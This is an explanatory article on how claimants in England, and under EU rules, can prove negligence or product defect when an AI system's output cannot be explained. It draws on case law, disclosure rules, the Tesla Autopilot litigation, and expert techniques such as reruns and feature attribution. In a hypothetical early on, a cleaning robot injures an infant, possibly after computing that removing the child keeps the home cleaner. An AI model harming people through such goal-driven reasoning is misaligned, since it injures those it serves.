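# Proving fault or defect when an AI system's output cannot be explained

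## What a claimant must prove, and where opacity gets in the way

In English civil law, a person who sues for harm, the claimant, has the burden of proof, so the claimant loses on any point the evidence leaves undecided. The standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. An AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant harmed by one must find a person or company to sue, then connect the system's output either to that defendant's carelessness or to a defect in a product. This connection is hard to make when nobody, including the developer, can explain why the system produced its output, a problem lawyers call opacity.

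The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the statutory body that keeps the law of England and Wales under review, gives the example of a household robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and they followed every applicable standard. In an enormous number of tests, it never injured anyone. A consumer buys one, and it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can establish why. The software may have classed the child as rubbish, or computed that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not dirty it.

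Some of the opacity in these cases comes from secrecy. Developers spend heavily on their models and guard the technical details, as the maker of a sentencing tool did in the American case of State v Loomis. A court can order a company to disclose those details, but disclosure does not remove the rest of the opacity, which comes from the mathematics. A modern AI system is a very large mathematical function that developers train on data instead of writing out rule by rule, and an expert who can inspect all of it may still be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output. The system's own explanation may be unreliable because it comes from the same statistical process.

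The Law Commission also identifies practical obstacles. Working out why a system acted as it did will usually require an expensive expert, who may need data that the developer protects as a trade secret. The supply chain may also be long. One firm may collect training data, another may train a general-purpose model, a third may adapt it to a particular task, and others may write the surrounding software or sell the finished system, sometimes from different countries.

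### Negligence

A negligence claim depends on fault, meaning a failure to take the care the law requires. *AI liability*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant's conduct fell below the required standard, that failure caused the loss, and the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

The infant's family will have little trouble showing that the robot's manufacturer owed a duty of care, because English law has recognised a manufacturer's duty to consumers since Donoghue v Stevenson (1932). Nobody yet knows how far the duties of companies further back in the supply chain extend. The Law Commission compares a hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool with the firm that prepared the tool's training data. The hospital can stop using the tool at any time but had little control over its design, while the data firm has no contact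 with patients but may have greatly influenced the tool's behaviour. Opacity adds to the uncertainty about duties, because a family that does not know what went wrong cannot identify whose work caused it.

The Commission thinks the manufacturer's apparent best defence, that the injury was unforeseeable given the clean test record, is weaker than it looks. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. It is enough to foresee that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant, for whatever reason. The Commission finds it awkward that every injury by an unpredictable system may therefore count as foreseeable in law, however unlikely it was.

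So the dispute moves to breach, which may well be the harder element. A manufacturer that took all reasonable precautions has breached no duty, even if the harm was foreseeable. Without an explanation of the software's output, the family will struggle to name the precaution that the manufacturer should have taken. If the software classed the child as rubbish, the manufacturer's carelessness might have been training it on too few images of crawling infants. If it treated the child as a source of dirt, the mistake would be in the goal the designers set. The manufacturer can cite its tests as evidence that it took reasonable care.

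Even if the family finds a lapse, such as a failure to test the robot with infants lying under blankets, they must still prove factual causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for that lapse. They would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the problem, and that the resulting change would have altered what the robot did on the day. This is hard to show when nobody can explain why the robot acted as it did. The defendant may also argue that the robot's unpredicted act was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the causal chain between the carelessness and the harm.

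### The 1987 Act

Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 offers a second route, strict liability, under which the claimant need not prove fault. Under section 2, the producer, a business that puts its own name on the product, and an importer are liable for damage wholly or partly caused by a defect. The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under section 3, a product has a defect if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers all the circumstances, including the marketing, the instructions and warnings, the uses one might reasonably expect, and when the product was supplied.

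Under section 4, a defendant has a defence if it proves that the defect was absent when it supplied the product. Crown Office Chambers' *Richard Lynagh KC & James Medd successfully defend a claim* reports that a court accepted that this burden falls on the defendant. If a robot learns or receives updates after sale, the parties could seriously dispute when the defect arose. Another defence protects a producer who proves that, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, a producer of such goods could not have been expected to discover the defect. An AI developer might try to use its system's opacity to support this second defence.

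The Act appeals to the family because they no longer have to say what the manufacturer should have done, which was the hardest question in negligence. They must still prove a defect in a machine whose workings nobody can explain, but the courts have been generous to claimants on that point.

### Proof without a known mechanism

The leading authority is *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd and Another*, a 2008 Court of Appeal decision. Mr Ide was seriously injured in a fall from a mountain bike, and its left handlebar fractured. According to Mondaq's *Ide v ATB Sales Ltd*, his expert thought that a defective handlebar had caused the fall, while the importer's expert thought that Mr Ide had lost control and that the fall had broken the handlebar. The trial judge rejected the importer's theory. The bike had been regularly maintained and showed no sign of misuse, so the judge inferred that the handlebar, having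 failed in normal use, was defective. The Court of Appeal agreed and held that it was unnecessary to identify the cause of the defect. In a joined appeal about a Lexus that caught fire in a garage, the court upheld a similar inference over rival theories of arson and faulty garage wiring.

This reasoning has a limit, set by the House of Lords in The Popi M (1985), a case about a ship that sank in calm seas. When every explanation offered is highly improbable, a judge may not treat the least improbable one as proved, so the claimant loses. Mr Ide avoided that result because neither explanation of his accident was improbable in itself, and the evidence ruled out one of them.

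Baker v KTM (2017) went further. Mr Baker was riding a two-year-old, well-maintained second-hand motorbike when the front brakes seized without warning and threw him off (Mondaq, *What does "defect" mean?*). The trial judge found that the brakes had seized because of galvanic corrosion, which occurs when different metals are in contact. KTM appealed on the ground that Mr Baker had identified no feature of the design or manufacture that led to the corrosion, and had no evidence that other manufacturers did better. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, holding that "it is not necessary to show how a defect was caused" (quoted in Serjeants' Inn Chambers, *Product liability*). It was enough that the brakes had corroded after normal use when standard brakes would not have.

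The decided case closest to the robot may be the High Court's *Al-Iqra & Ors v DSG Retail Ltd* (2019), which concerned a fan heater and a house fire that badly injured two small boys. The heater carried the required safety certification. The retailer had sold 16,352 of them, and its databases showed no returns for fire or heat-related problems. The judge found neither side's expert helpful and relied instead on the mother, who had seen flames coming from the heater, and on a fire investigator who had examined the room that day. The judge found that the heater had started the fire and that nobody had misused it, and therefore held that it was defective, even though it was certified, the retailer's records showed no similar problems, and no one had identified the mechanism.

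On that reasoning, the infant's family has a good claim under the 1987 Act. A cleaning robot that injures a child in normal use falls below the safety that people are entitled to expect, as does a heater that bursts into flames. The family need not choose between the two theories of what the robot's software did, but they would need solid evidence that the robot caused the injury and that nobody had tampered with it. The Law Commission uses the example to test the law of negligence, under which the family's prospects are much worse.

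Negligence has a comparable rule, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). In Scott v London and St Katherine Docks (1865), bags of sugar fell from a warehouse crane on to a customs officer. The court held that carelessness may be inferred if the defendant controlled the thing that caused the accident, such accidents do not ordinarily happen when those in control take care, and the defendant offers no explanation. The claimant still bears the burden of proof throughout. In Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat (1988), a coach crossed a central reservation and hit an oncoming bus. The Privy Council found for the defendants because the driver's evidence that another car had cut in front was enough to displace the inference.

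Sacks of sugar do not fall if people handle them properly, but a system that learns from data may do something harmful even after its makers have taken every reasonable step. The Law Commission observes that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". Unlike the warehouse owner, the robot's manufacturer could therefore defeat an inference of fault with evidence of thorough testing, even if it has no idea why the robot did what it did.

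### Where the inference fails for AI

A robot plainly should not injure an infant, but many AI errors are less obviously defects. Suppose a diagnostic tool finds 95 of every 100 tumours, as its maker states. A patient whose tumour it misses cannot prove a defect from the miss alone, because the tool will miss five in every 100 even when it works as described. The patient would have to show that people are entitled to expect a better rate, or that the tool did worse than its stated rate on similar scans. Either argument requires data about the tool's performance across many patients.

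The courts have faced a similar problem with medical implants. In Wilkes v DePuy (2016), the steel shaft of an artificial hip fractured inside the patient. Even so, the claim under the Act failed because the claimant had not established a defect, according to the New Law Journal's *Consumer protection* (2017). In Gee v DePuy (2018), in a passage the High Court quoted in the heater case, Mrs Justice Andrews held that a claimant need not prove the precise mechanism but must establish what it was about the product's "state or behaviour", or the risks it posed, that made it less safe than people were entitled to expect. An exploding fridge meets that test without further evidence, but a wrong answer from a system that everybody knows to be fallible may not.

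Comparison with a standard product is also less useful for AI systems. Mr Baker's brakes corroded when ordinary brakes would not have, and a claimant can sometimes point to one bad item in a good batch. Copies of a trained model are normally identical, so if one has a flaw they all do, and the claimant has to compare the model with something else, perhaps a rival system or a competent human.

Something other than a defect may have caused the harm. *Love v Halfords Ltd* (2014), another bicycle case, failed because the judge found that an earlier incident had weakened the part that broke and did not accept the claimant's denial of a repair. The owner of an AI system may have changed its settings, connected it to other software or given it poor instructions. The claimant must rule out each possibility before a court can infer a defect, and doing so may require records that the claimant lacks.

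### The Taskforce's case for the common law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, gave the most confident answer to these difficulties in July 2026. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), explains how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind any court, but judges are likely to consult it. The Taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). Judges have adapted the law to new technologies before, case by case, and the Taskforce expects AI to pose no greater difficulties.

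*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes several methods that courts already use when causation is hard to prove. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010), the Court of Appeal held that where a defendant's breach of duty has caused a gap in the evidence, the judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. A developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but did not could face the same treatment. Experts may fill other gaps by experiment, such as rerunning the system with different inputs or safeguards.

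Where the uncertainty is scientific, the Taskforce turns to Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002). Workers had developed the asbestos cancer mesothelioma after more than one employer had exposed them to asbestos, and science could not show whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords accepted proof that each employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that the black-box nature of AI might lead a court to depart from the usual test in a similar way. Another rule, on material contribution to damage, can make a defendant liable when several wrongdoers together caused a harm that none of them can be shown to have caused alone. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" against using it (quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). The Taskforce also responds to the argument that an autonomous system breaks the chain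 of causation by comparing the system to a child, whose acts usually do not break it.

This is a serious argument, and it may well be right about causation. But Fairchild and the rule on material contribution help a claimant who has already proved that the defendant was careless, and Keefe also starts from a breach of duty. None of them helps the infant's family show that the robot's manufacturer did anything wrong. The Taskforce is more guarded about breach. Mandagere reports its view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. For machine learning, the Taskforce expects courts to examine the training data and the testing of outputs, since even the developers may not know how the software came to work as it does.

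The Taskforce has reservations about causation as well. No court has applied Fairchild outside personal injury, so a business that loses money through an AI system's error may be unable to rely on it. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that certainty on causation might have to wait for decided cases, though he considered the gap more theoretical than real. That judgement is hard to test because no court appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure so far. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, had asked during the consultation for clearer direction on errors that cause harm without obvious human fault.

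The statement describes a way for hospital patients to avoid part of this problem. An NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The extent of this liability is uncertain. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), the Supreme Court described such a duty as one to see that others perform the delegated work carefully, which suggests that a patient might still have to show that somebody was careless.

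The clearest gap concerns software supplied without a physical product. The Taskforce considers that the 1987 Act generally covers AI only as part of something tangible, a limit the Law Commission was already due to review. According to Clyde & Co, radiology equipment with built-in AI might fall within the Act, but a chatbot that a clinician consults probably does not. A patient harmed by a chatbot's wrong answer therefore cannot rely on the generous rulings in Ide and Baker. If the clinician acted reasonably in relying on the answer, the claim against the clinician fails too. The patient must then prove that the developer or supplier was careless, largely from documents and data which that defendant holds.

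## Getting the evidence: disclosure, logs and trade secrets

A claimant in an AI case usually starts with an injury and a guess about its cause, while the developer, the seller or a hospital holds the records that could confirm the guess. Disclosure is the process by which one side must reveal relevant documents and data to the other. The records most worth asking for are these:

| Record | What it can help to prove |
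|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which system produced the output, and whether a flaw already existed when the defendant supplied it |
| Input and output logs | What the system received and did, and whether the user's own input was to blame |
| Instructions given to the system, including any the user never sees | Whether the supplier asked for something unsafe or left out a safeguard |
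| Test results | The error rate the developer knew about, and the situations it never tested |
| Incident reports | Whether earlier failures had warned the defendant |
| Records of changes | Whether an update introduced the problem, and whether a fix was available |

The evidence a claimant most needs depends on the claim. If a diagnostic tool missed a patient's tumour, the patient most needs the tool's test results, since the miss alone does not prove a defect. If the family of the infant injured by the cleaning robot sue under the 1987 Act, they mostly need the robot's log, to show that the robot caused the injury in normal use. If they sue in negligence, they would want the incident reports, since a clean test record would be a weaker defence for a manufacturer that had heard of near misses in other homes.

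### Preserving the records

The claimant has to make sure that the records survive before arguing about who may see them. Developers update their models often and retire old versions, and many companies delete logs on a fixed schedule. An update to a robot may overwrite the software that was running on the day of the accident. An expert may later be able to rerun the model, but only if someone has preserved it. The claimant's first letter should therefore ask every company in the supply chain to preserve its records, and should specify the product, the account, the date and time, and each kind of record wanted.

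The letter has some legal force. In larger English claims, a practice direction on electronic documents requires lawyers to warn their clients, as soon as litigation is in prospect, to keep relevant material that they would otherwise routinely delete. A company that has received a detailed letter will find it hard to say later that it did not expect a claim. If it will not cooperate, the court can order it to preserve the evidence, even before a claim begins. Under section 33 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, the High Court can also order the inspection of property, such as the robot, and experiments on it. The family should protect the evidence too, by disconnecting the robot and leaving it switched off.

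### The English routes

Under the protocol for personal injury claims, a defendant that denies liability should send the documents that are material to the dispute along with its reply. A patient can also ask a hospital for her own personal data under data protection law, usually for free. This may get her the scan and the tool's output, but not the developer's tests.

If the defendant sends too little, the claimant can apply for disclosure before suing, under rule 31.16 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Both sides must be likely to be parties to the claim, and the defendant must be someone who would have to disclose the documents in it anyway. Early disclosure must also be desirable to resolve the case fairly, avoid proceedings or save costs. In Black v Sumitomo (2001), the Court of Appeal read "likely" to mean only "may well", and said that a narrow request has a better chance even if the complaint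 is somewhat speculative. A family asking for one robot's log for one afternoon is therefore in a good position, but a request for all the training data would probably fail.

An applicant for disclosure before a claim normally pays the other side's costs of the application and of producing the documents, even if the application succeeds. Injured claimants are generally protected from paying a defendant's costs, but that protection does not cover these applications.

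Once a personal injury claim is under way, the court usually orders standard disclosure. Each party must make a reasonable search for the documents it relies on and for those that damage its own case or that damage or support another party's. The rules define a document as anything that records information, so logs, hidden instructions and the files that make up a model all qualify. A claimant who thinks something is missing can apply for specific disclosure of it. Business claims in the specialist commercial courts follow a different scheme, in which the parties list the issues and the court decides how widely they must search on each one.

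A party need only disclose what is or has been in its control. A hospital that uses a developer's tool over the internet may hold the tool's answers but none of the test results, unless its contract gives it a right to inspect them. The claimant must then seek a disclosure order against the developer, who is not a party to the case. Under rule 31.17, the documents must be likely to support the applicant's case or harm another party's, and disclosure must be necessary to dispose of the claim fairly or to save costs. This order is available only after proceedings have begun, so it does not help a claimant who cannot yet tell whom to sue. That claimant can seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 House of Lords decision, which obliges someone mixed up in another's wrongdoing, even innocently, to reveal who the wrongdoer is. The claimant must show at least an arguable wrong, which is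 harder when the system's output cannot be explained.

Many upstream developers are American. An English court can send a request for evidence to a court abroad, or the claimant can apply directly to a US federal court. Section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code allows the federal court to order disclosure for use in foreign proceedings. Either route requires more lawyers and takes longer.

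When evidence is missing, English judges have been willing to hold its absence against the party responsible since Armory v Delamirie (1722), in which a jeweller kept the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The court told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced them. Modern courts are more cautious. In Malhotra v Dhawan (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a judge may resolve a doubt against someone who has deliberately destroyed evidence, but need not reject testimony that the judge believes to be true. Under Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority (1998), which concerned a doctor who did not testify, the claimant must also have some evidence on the point, however weak, before a court can count such silence against the defendant.

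Routine deletion before anyone had thought of a claim will seldom justify this kind of inference. The claimant may do better relying on Keefe, in which a shipping company had failed to measure the noise its employee worked in. But Keefe helps only if the defendant had a duty to make the missing record, and for most AI systems in Britain no statute clearly requires such a record.

### Trade secrets

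An English court will not excuse a company from disclosing a document merely because it is confidential. In Science Research Council v Nassé (1979), the House of Lords held that a court should order disclosure if it is necessary to dispose of the case fairly, and that the judge may read the document privately before deciding. The usual compromise is a confidentiality ring, an order that limits access to named people who promise not to pass the material on. The court may let an expert examine source code only on an offline computer, and it can sit in private while witnesses discuss the code. The rules also forbid a party to use disclosed documents outside the case, at least until someone reads them out or refers to them at a public hearing.

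Developers may ask for a confidentiality ring that admits only outside lawyers and experts. In OnePlus v Mitsubishi (2020), a patent dispute, the Court of Appeal said that it would be exceptional to deny all of a party's representatives access to documents important at trial. An injured patient does not compete with the developer and has little use for its code, so her main concern is that the ring includes her expert. In Infederation v Google (2020), Google wanted to rely on confidential documents about its search-ranking algorithms without showing them to the other side's expert. The High Court made Google choose between admitting the expert and not relying on the documents.

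State v Loomis, an American sentencing case, shows how a challenge can fail without anyone examining how the system works. A Wisconsin court sentenced Mr Loomis partly on the basis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimated his risk of reoffending. He argued that he was entitled to an individualised sentence based on accurate information, but the method behind the score was a trade secret. According to the Law Commission, the state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge partly because the score used public data and his own answers, and partly because it was not the only factor in the sentence. Justice Abrahamson observed that people routinely asked the developers how the tool worked and got few answers.

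Mr Loomis could check the tool's inputs but not how it weighed his answers, which is what an expert would most want to know. His case was a criminal one in another legal system, so it is not a guide to how an English judge would treat a civil claim. But it shows why a claimant should press early for a confidentiality ring and not accept a list of inputs instead.

### The European rules

Courts in many EU countries give claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than English courts do, and the EU has tried twice to write disclosure rules for cases like these. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and since withdrawn, would have covered fault-based claims. Article 9 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive covers strict liability claims for defective products, including software, that are placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

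The withdrawn proposal was narrower than Article 9 because it applied only to "high-risk" AI systems, the category that the EU's AI Act regulates most heavily, but it otherwise gave claimants broader rights. Someone who had not yet sued could apply to the court after the system's provider or user had refused a request for evidence. A claimant who had already sued could obtain an order against a company outside the case, after making all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court could also order that evidence be preserved. Article 9 gives the claimant a right only against the defendant, and only once proceedings have begun, though it leaves any national rules on earlier disclosure in place. It also lets the defendant demand evidence from the claimant.

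A person seeking evidence under Article 9 must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is much less than proving it on the balance of probabilities. Article 3 set the same threshold for people who had not yet sued. Both articles limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and both require the court to weigh trade secrets and allow it to protect them. Article 9 adds that the court can require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is useful in AI cases because a developer might not satisfy an order by handing over raw logs.

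The consequences of refusal also differ. Under Article 3, if a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the missing evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant could disprove it. Under Article 10 of the 2024 Directive, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires. If the diagnostic tool's developer withheld the tool's performance data, the patient would no longer have to prove the defect, but this presumption would not establish that the missed tumour had made her condition worse.

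English judges can also strike out the defence of a party that defies a disclosure order, and that party may then lose the whole case. But no rule under the 1987 Act requires them to presume a defect when a defendant refuses disclosure, and the Law Commission's list of key proposals for reforming the Act, published in October 2026, includes no change to disclosure.

Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has "at its disposal". A company that lawfully deleted its logs before the claim arrived has probably not refused to disclose them, so the presumption may not help the claimant. Claimants therefore depend heavily on how long the law requires companies to keep their logs.

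### Six months of logs, three years to sue

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to a business or public body that uses the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, may change the period.

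None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation also removed machinery, such as industrial robots, from the Act's direct requirements, and requires the Commission to add matching ones to machinery law by August 2028.

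Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys a high-risk diagnostic tool placed on the market in late 2028. On 1 March 2029 the tool misses a tumour. If the hospital keeps its logs only for the six-month minimum, it can delete the entry from 1 September 2029. The patient's cancer comes to light on 1 March 2030, and if she then learns enough to start the three-year limit under the 2024 Directive, she has until 1 March 2033 to sue. The hospital may have deleted the log six months before she knew anything was wrong, and three and a half years before her deadline.

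She could argue that six months is too short a period for a cancer-screening tool, since the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose and six months is only the minimum. The argument seems good, but winning it would not restore the log. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That might show how the developer designed and tested the tool, but not what the tool did with her scan.

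### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. For years Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sought the "collision snapshot", a file that recorded what the car's cameras had detected. Tesla told them it did not have the file.

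Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file to Tesla's servers straight after the crash, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company probably then deleted the central copy. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted.

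In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the unit that held the snapshot, but the plaintiffs' experts objected that starting it might overwrite the data. The two sides agreed to let a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas examine the unit. Working from a forensic copy, he found the key data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. It called its handling clumsy but denied hiding anything. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to repay the cost of retrieving the data.

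In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify punishment. A business coalition also objects to any duty to adopt non-standard safety features, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

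It is hard to know how much the missing file influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute over it irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it had probably had a significant effect. The file showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path through Mr Angulo's parked truck. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned Mr McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the file proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching. A car at 62 mph covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, though an attentive driver might have seen the truck from further away. The file did not show why the software planned a path through an obstacle it had already detected.

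## What experts can show about why a system acted as it did

The Tesla plaintiffs won without showing why the car's software planned the path it did, and other claimants may not need to explain a system's behavior either. An expert in an AI case may have to say what the system did, whether it would have done the same without the alleged fault, and whether it was less safe than it should have been. Experts can do much of this without understanding the model's inner workings.

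Good logs may be enough to show what the system did. To show that it was less safe than it should have been, the expert can compare its error rate with that of an earlier version, a rival product or a competent human. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reports the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc's argument that the usual test of a defect suits AI badly because it focuses on a product's static condition rather than its behavior. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects".

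Opacity causes the most difficulty when an expert has to say whether the harm would have happened without the alleged fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted in its draft statement that courts may need expert evidence on this point, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. An expert can often answer the question by correcting the alleged fault and running the system again. The expert needs to explain the model's inner workings mainly when nobody can run that experiment, or when the claimant does not know what the defendant should have done differently and so cannot say what to change.

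### Rerunning the case with one thing changed

Suppose the cleaning robot's manufacturer had finished an update that recognised infants under blankets, but delayed releasing it. An expert can load the software from the day of the accident and feed it the recorded camera images. If the software again steers the robot into the infant, the expert installs the update, changes nothing else and runs the same images again. If the robot now stops, that is strong evidence that the delay caused the injury, even if nobody can explain how either version recognises anything.

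The expert has to reproduce the original output first, because otherwise any difference in the later run might have another cause. This can be difficult with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Turning off the randomness may not be enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a large model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers varied because the number of requests that a server handles together slightly alters its arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

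Without such a fix, an expert can run the case many times and report how often each kind of answer appears. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 400 of 1,000 runs without a safeguard and in 10 of 1,000 with it, the safeguard would probably have prevented the answer that the claimant received.

Faults in training are much harder to test this way. A claimant who says that the developer used too few images of crawling infants needs a new model with better training data, and training a large model again may cost more than the claim is worth. An expert would also need to train several new models, because one might not settle the point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared models, including some for medical imaging, that differed only in the random choices made during training. The models did about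 equally well on standard tests but differed on harder ones.

The parties may also disagree about what to change in a rerun. The claimant will want to test the strictest safeguard available, while the defendant will want to test the weakest one a careful developer might have used. The expert should test both and leave the choice to the judge. A rerun also tests only the software, so if the safeguard would have sent a scan to a radiologist, someone still has to say what the radiologist would have seen.

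### From 80 missed tumours to one patient

Suppose a developer plans for its diagnostic tool to sharpen blurred scans and read them again, but releases the tool without this check. Over 10,000 comparable scans, the tool misses 80 tumours without the check and 30 with it. A patient whose tumour the tool missed sues the developer.

If those scans contain 1,600 tumours, the tool finds 95% of them without the check, as its developer states, and about 98% with it. The patient can argue that 95% was not good enough when a simple check would have found more. The developer might reply that the check also produces more false alarms, and neither argument depends on how the model works.

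On causation, the check would have prevented 50 of the 80 misses, or 62.5%. If the court knows only that the patient is one of the 80, the check would more likely than not have found her tumour. If the tool would still have missed 50 tumours with the check, the check would have prevented only 30 of the 80 misses, or 37.5%, and she would have failed to prove causation. Lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test because the preventable share exceeds half only when the fault more than doubles the number of misses.

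English courts have sometimes relied on statistical evidence of risk to decide causation. In Novartis Grimsby v Cookson (2007), a smoker who had worked with dyes developed bladder cancer. The Court of Appeal accepted that his work had caused it, on evidence that his exposure at work accounted for 70 to 75% of his risk. In XYZ v Schering (2002), women who had suffered blood clots sued the makers of newer contraceptive pills under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. They had to show that these pills carried at least twice the risk of older ones. The judge found that the risk was about 1.7 times as high, which meant the extra risk would account for about 41% of the clots, and the claims failed.

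The Supreme Court was more wary in Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011). Enid Costello, an office worker, had died of mesothelioma after exposure to asbestos at her employer's factory, which raised her risk 18% above the background level. Her daughter won because the court applied the special rule from Fairchild, so the result did not depend on the doubling test. But several judges warned against using group figures to decide what caused one person's illness. Lord Rodger stressed that a statistic about a population does not prove what happened to a particular claimant, and Lord Kerr feared that such evidence could carry a false air of authority. Lord Phillips was readier to use the test, provided the data were sound.

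The diagnostic example shows why they worried. If the check would have found 62.5% of the missed tumours, all 80 patients could win, although the tool would have missed 30 of their tumours anyway. If it would have found only 37.5%, all 80 would lose, although the missing check had harmed 30 of them. The average may also hide differences between patients. In the 62.5% case, if the 50 tumours that the check finds were all on blurred scans and the other 30 were on sharp ones, the check would have helped every patient with a blurred scan and nobody else, so no individual patient's chance would have been 62.5%.

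The objection to this caution is that group figures may be the best evidence a claimant has, and a court that ignores them will reject some claims that are probably right. With software, though, there is often better evidence. The expert can run the original tool on the patient's own scan to confirm that it misses the tumour, then add the check and see whether the tool finds the tumour. No such test could show what would have happened to Mrs Costello without the asbestos. If the hospital has kept the scan and someone has kept the model, the patient may not need to rely on evidence about the other 79 people.

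She would still have to prove that finding the tumour earlier would have helped, and evidence about the AI tool cannot show that. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis by nine months and reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

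### Feature attribution

An expert who does not know what to change may start with feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. SHAP, also popular, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In effect, it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes.

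Suppose a tool recommends a biopsy for anyone who scores above 25, and a typical patient scores 10. The claimant's recorded age alone would raise her score to 20, the size of her lump alone would raise it to 30, and together they raise it to 60. Age adds 10 points if counted before the lump and 30 if counted after it. SHAP averages these two figures, so it attributes 20 points of the 50-point increase to age and the other 30 to the lump.

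Suppose the hospital had entered the patient's age incorrectly and the biopsy was unnecessary. An expert could truthfully testify that age contributed 40% of the increase in her score. But with a typical age instead, she would have scored 30, and the tool would still have recommended the biopsy. The hospital's mistake therefore fails the test of factual causation, however large the SHAP value for age.

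These scores also depend on what the expert compares the claimant with. If the comparison group contained only patients of the claimant's recorded age, SHAP would give age no credit. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, showed how much the choice of method matters by applying four methods to one model's prediction about one person, based on 12 pieces of information. One version of SHAP gave great weight to the first piece, while DiCE gave most weight to the ninth. Neither can be proved right mathematically, because there is no unique way to divide a complicated model's output among its inputs.

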